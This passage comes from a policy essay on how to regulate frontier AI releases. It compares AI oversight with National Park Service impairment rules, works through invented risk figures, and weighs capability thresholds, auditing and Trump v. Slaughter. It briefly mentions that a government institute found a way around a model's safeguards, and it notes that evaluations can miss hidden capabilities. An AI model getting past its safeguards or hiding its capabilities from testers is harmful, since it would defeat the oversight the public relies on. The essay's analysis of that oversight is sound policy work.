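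But the Park Service could control the land without understanding it, as the long dispute over Salt Creek showed. Congress could also reduce an AI regulator's disadvantage by giving it a legal right to test models.

Damage in a park is mostly local, and scientists can often compare a damaged place with an undamaged one nearby. There is no such comparison for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody could undo one that killed many people. In the multitask model, this is the worst case for restraint, because people would notice almost none of the harm the regulator prevented.

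Parks and AI also differ less than they seem to in how easily mistakes can be corrected. Wolves had nearly vanished from the parks outside Alaska before the Service decided they were worth keeping, and nonnative trout still live in many park watersheds. Some AI mistakes are easier to correct than those. Anthropic could switch off two models in June because it ran them itself, although no company can recall a model once it has published the files. A regulator can also learn from smaller incidents, even if they are little help in estimating the chance of a very large one.

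Speed is a bigger problem, because the argument over twelve jeeps a day lasted ten years, while labs now replace their leading models within months. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest bill before Congress but complain that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. But much of the delay in the parks came from arguing over what "unimpaired" meant, and a clearer statute could avoid some of that.

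The Park Service has no foreign rival that gains when it closes a road. The National Interest argues that a country facing a great-power challenger needs clear, central rules that encourage commercial development. Competition with China does increase the disadvantages of delay, and it can reduce the benefits if a Chinese lab would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway. Both effects depend on how far behind the rival is, so competition is a reason to estimate the disadvantages of a delay rather than rule delays out. Some restraints even help in a rivalry, such as rules that make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model.

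### One release decision, in figures

The following example, with invented figures, shows what each device would do. A lab wants to release a model today, and the regulator could make it wait a month while testers look for dangers and engineers fix what they find. The delay would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. The feared accident would do $500 billion of damage, and five expert teams disagree about how much the testing and fixes would reduce its probability.

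The delay breaks even if it removes a risk of 2/500, or 0.4 percent.

| Team | Risk the delay would remove | Expected damage avoided | Net value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| B | 0.2% | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| C | 0.3% | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| D | 1% | $5 billion | +$3 billion |
| E | 3% | $15 billion | +$13 billion |

An agency with an unranked dual mandate could defend either releasing or delaying. Three of the five teams think the delay isn't worth its cost, and the median estimate of 0.3 percent supports a release. The average estimate is 0.92 percent, which makes the delay worth more than twice what it costs. If the teams are equally credible, the average is the better guide because it gives proper weight to a small chance of a huge loss. But the average depends heavily on Team E. Without that team, it falls to 0.4 percent,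 and the delay is worth only what it costs.

The case also shows why it matters who bears the harm. Suppose the lab bore the whole $2 billion and could lose at most $50 billion before it went bankrupt. It would break even at 4 percent, so it would want to release the model even if it believed Team E.

Competition weakens the case for delay. If there were an even chance that a rival would cause the same accident anyway, the delay would remove only half as much risk, and the teams' estimates would have to reach 0.8 percent to justify it. The average estimate would still be just high enough.

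### What "safety first" would forbid

Read literally, a rule that safety always comes first forbids any risk the regulator could reduce. It would require the delay even if all five teams agreed on 0.1 percent, at a cost of $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. It would also require another month whenever more testing could remove any more risk. If Team E is right and each further month removes half as much risk as the month before, the first three months remove 3, 1.5 and 0.75 percentage points, and each is worth its cost. The fourth removes 0.375 points, slightly too little to justify the cost, but the rule would still require it and every month after it.

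A regulator that put safety first and accepted no risk could not work for long. The FAA puts safety first and still lets airlines fly, because its officials decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI regulator would have to do the same, and could then gradually favour promotion while still officially putting safety first. For example, it could call a 0.3 percent risk acceptable and approve a release, much as the Park Service tried to allow 540 snowmobiles a day by calling their impact acceptable.

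Both sides of a dispute can also be concerned about safety. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June, officials worried that attackers might use them. Wilf-Townsend (2026), a law professor, recounts in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that a large group of cybersecurity experts objected. They said Lutnick had undermined efforts to defend computer systems, and they worried that defenders would have to do without the models. Lutnick could not have used a safety-first rule to determine which danger was greater.

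A ranking is more useful for deciding what to do when the evidence is uncertain. If credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the ranking could require the regulator to choose the safer course until it has better evidence. In the invented case, the regulator would wait a month. The Park Service's 1988 manual had a similar rule for possible impairments.

Doubt about AI may never go away, though, so this kind of ranking also needs a limit. The law could let the regulator extend a delay only if it names the new test it will run and explains how the result could change the decision. That would stop it from prolonging a delay just because experts still disagree.

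### Capability thresholds in place of impairment

AI's closest equivalent to an impairment test is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a lab or regulator must act. One example would be the ability to give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Gadinis writes that every major lab now publishes a safety framework naming capabilities that would stop a launch.

One clear advantage of capability thresholds over the parks' test is that testers can measure an ability before anyone gets hurt, whereas the Park Service often learned about damage only after years of traffic. Their weakness is that they measure only what a model can do, while its danger also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how prepared the potential victims are. Two models with the same score could therefore deserve different treatment.

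The tests are still poor. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models. Models outgrow the benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can soon be out of date because the systems keep changing.

Uncertainty can be large even in a simple test. Suppose testers try 100 times to get help with a weapon and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 3 percent. Testers therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.4 percent would take about 750 straight refusals. These rates measure failures per attempt, not the chance of a catastrophe, but a model with millions of users would get a great many attempts.

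The calculation also depends on the testers behaving like attackers, who may be more inventive. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that less skilled testers might have missed. A low score may mean only that nobody has yet worked out how to get the model to show the ability.

Access has improved somewhat. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had a month of access to unreleased models at four labs this spring. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could withstand deception. A regulator using these levels could at least state how much confidence a passing result deserves.

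Thresholds can therefore replace only half of an impairment test. A score above the threshold is a good reason to stop a release, but a lower score doesn't show that the model is safe. No current test of a frontier model could support a conclusion as confident as a park superintendent's finding of no impairment.

Nguyen and colleagues would certify a lab's procedures and its continuous monitoring, and would state openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This approach suits models that change often. But an inspector can approve a procedure without learning whether it works, a risk familiar from the paper-based inspection at Three Mile Island.

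Someone also has to set the threshold. A lab that sets its own can raise it when a model comes close. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants federal minimum standards for labs' safety frameworks, with independent checks that the labs meet them. It also wants the government to see models that labs use only internally. That access would fill a gap, because a test that applies only at release would miss any harm a model does before then.

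In the invented case, the law might require a delay whenever the highest credible estimate of the risk is above 0.4 percent. Team E's estimate is 3 percent, so the release is delayed. This is sensible here because, on these estimates, waiting wastes at most $1.5 billion, while releasing the model could mean missing out on a delay worth $13 billion.

The same rule can be too cautious in other cases. If the highest estimate were 0.5 percent, the rule would still require a delay, even though releasing the model could forgo at most $0.5 billion. The highest estimate also tends to rise as more teams take part, so anyone who wanted to stop a release could look for another team likely to give a higher estimate.

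The rule could drift towards promotion if officials can choose its inputs. They might dismiss Team E as unqualified and then Team D, or decide that the accident would cost only $50 billion. That lower cost would move the break-even point to 4 percent, and even Team E's figure would then permit the release. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the teams and set the cost of the accident before seeing any results. It would also need an automatic consequence for crossing the threshold, which Yellowstone's noise thresholds never had.

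### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of separation

In the hypothetical case, a separate safety body with no duty to promote AI would have little reason to weigh the $2 billion, so it would probably order the delay whichever of the five estimates it used. Such a body could be as overcautious as a literal safety-first rule, unless its statute also specified how much risk to accept.

The regulator could also drift toward promotion if a president wanted a model released. Congress used to be able to guard against this partly by putting several commissioners in charge and letting the president fire them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court took that option away for most regulators.

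The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* began in March 2025, when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse her of doing anything wrong. In 2026, six justices upheld the firing and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such firings.

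Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. On his account, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does this by writing binding rules, deciding cases itself and suing companies.

A regulator that set binding tests for AI models or blocked their release would almost certainly be using executive power too. The reasoning seems to cover the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which writes rules and enforces them against reactor owners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their removal.

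The decision leaves more of separation intact than some commentary suggests. Congress can still create a regulator whose only purpose is safety and keep it out of any department that promotes AI. In earlier cases, the Court removed the unlawful job protection and left the rest of the statute in force. A duty to apply a published test or give written reasons should therefore survive, as should judicial review. A president could replace the agency's head with someone more lenient, but the replacement would still have to explain a change of policy, as Judge Sullivan required of the Park Service.

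The Court also left some questions open:

- It did not decide whether Congress may protect officials at the Federal Reserve, whose role may follow the tradition of the early national banks. An AI regulator has no comparable history to point to.
- It said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and it distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI testing body that only reported to Congress might qualify.
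- It left aside specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges also have protected terms.

A testing body that reports to Congress is the most promising device for frontier AI. It couldn't block a model, and judges might not let it force a lab to hand one over. But it could publish its own risk estimates next to the regulator's decisions, so that Congress and the public could see whether the regulator had started to ignore those estimates.

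Roberts made a serious argument against independence. He wrote that voters should know whom to blame, and that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress. Members of Congress from timber states pressured the Forest Service, which partly supports his argument. But the Forest Service was never independent of the president, so its history also shows that presidential control doesn't stop congressional committees from pressuring an agency.

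Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* argues the opposite, that regulators have to weigh conflicting evidence and values and that commissioners with different politics can do this better together. This matters for AI because the five teams' estimates can't by themselves determine how cautious to be. According to the article, though, the ruling will probably change little.

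Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences, because the president now also controls the wide powers Congress gave these agencies to make rules and judge disputes. He warned that a business out of favor could escape one agency and then face another. Presidents can also require agencies to submit their rules for White House review, and can reclassify staff to make them easier to fire. Reclassification could affect an AI regulator's testers as well as its head.

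Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department is a real example of this worry. In February the company refused some of the department's contract terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a label officials usually reserve for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the designation, Wilf-Townsend reports. The designation was a form of restraint, but it had little to do with how the company's models might harm the public. He adds that a future administration could just as easily favor a lab it regarded as a national champion.

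Slaughter applies only to the president's power over federal officials, so states can still protect their own regulators from the White House. In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. All three would put the federal regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president can already fire the people in charge.

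### Separating the steps of a safety review

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different kind of separation. They leave aside the split between promotion and restraint, and divide the safety work itself into three parts, each with its own source of money:

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: defining "safe" and "tested" | A neutral standards process | Sources outside the AI industry only |
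| Infrastructure: building shared testing tools | An AI engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Research and civil-rights groups such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, working with other evaluators | Multiyear commitments from AI companies, tied to access |

The plan uses the industry's money where it can do the least damage. A lab that helps pay for testing software gains little influence over what counts as safe, and if every evaluator uses the same software, outsiders can compare results. Because the plan ties money to access, a lab can't quietly withdraw one while still providing the other. The plan also covers models that labs use only internally.

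The proposal calls for rules on handling secrets to be settled before the first alarming result arrives. The public would get unclassified ratings, the lab would get confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details. The proposal warns that officials tend to classify more and more information when nobody has defined the limits. Public ratings would also leave a record that outsiders could check for drift.

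In the invented case, this plan would make the five estimates more trustworthy and easier to compare. But none of the three functions includes the power to block a release, so an official would still have to decide whether to delay the model, and after *Slaughter* that official would answer to the president.

The plan has other difficulties. Standards writers need to learn from test results, so the separate bodies would have to cooperate closely, and a 30-day review leaves little time for that. Funding from outside the industry also carries risks. Congress could cut an appropriation to punish an inconvenient standard, and a charitable foundation might favor caution or growth for reasons of its own. The paper itself mentions "composition drift" at FINRA, where critics worry that public members with conflicts of interest can move a board away from public priorities even when public members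 outnumber industry representatives.

The plan rightly puts as much emphasis on money and access as on organizational structure. The offshore drilling bureaus were separate for fifteen years and still struggled to hire engineers. To avoid the same problem, the plan would fund scholarships in return for service and restrict staff moves to the labs, so that evaluation becomes a career in itself.

### A private standards board

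Gadinis would have a private board set the standards and outside auditors check compliance. He points out that labs already have rules and review committees. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. But he doesn't trust a company's own structure to restrain it, because OpenAI designed its nonprofit board to check its chief executive, and the board failed as soon as it tried to do so.

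His model is the international accounting board, whose members draw their salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. A similar AI board could pay well, work quickly and serve several countries, and no president could fire its members.

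Others have reached similar conclusions since *Slaughter*. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, calls the ruling an opportunity for independent verification, though he runs Fathom, an organization that promotes such verification. Wilf-Townsend, who is more cautious, thinks private auditors could partly buffer against political pressure, with a federal agency holding them accountable. He also notes that the Court may become less willing to let private bodies exercise government power, which would be a problem for a private board whose rules bound companies without official approval.

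The accounting model is also less independent of government than it looks. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, explains that American accounting standards have legal force because the SEC recognizes the private board that writes them. Gorsuch observes that no statute formally protected the SEC's commissioners from removal and that their independence rested mainly on custom. A president who disliked an AI standard could therefore replace the officials whose recognition gives it legal force. That would take longer and attract more attention than ordering a lab to suspend a model on a Friday evening, so a private board would still offer some protection.

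A bigger difference is what the auditors check. Accountants mostly compare a company's statements with records of past events. An AI auditor can confirm that a lab ran the required tests, but those tests may not show what the model can do. Gadinis's plan would be good at catching labs that skip their own procedures, but much less useful if every lab followed the same inadequate standard.

How auditors are paid also matters. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When auditors were instead assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and checked more closely, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The study can't show which of these changes mattered most, and a second inspector can measure a factory's smoke more easily than the chance of an AI disaster. But if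 auditors misreport pollution that others can measure, they will probably also misreport AI risks that nobody can check.

The labs' arrangement looks more like Gujarat before the changes. In September six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The dates for their control standards fall in January, so some auditors may start work before the companies have settled what to check.

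In the invented case, a lab that could choose its own auditor would pick Team A, B or C and release the model. Random assignment would remove that bias, but the release would be delayed only if the lab drew Team D or E, a two-in-five chance. Hiring all five teams and publishing their estimates would cost very little compared with a $2 billion delay. The regulator would still need a rule, fixed in advance, for turning five different estimates into one decision.
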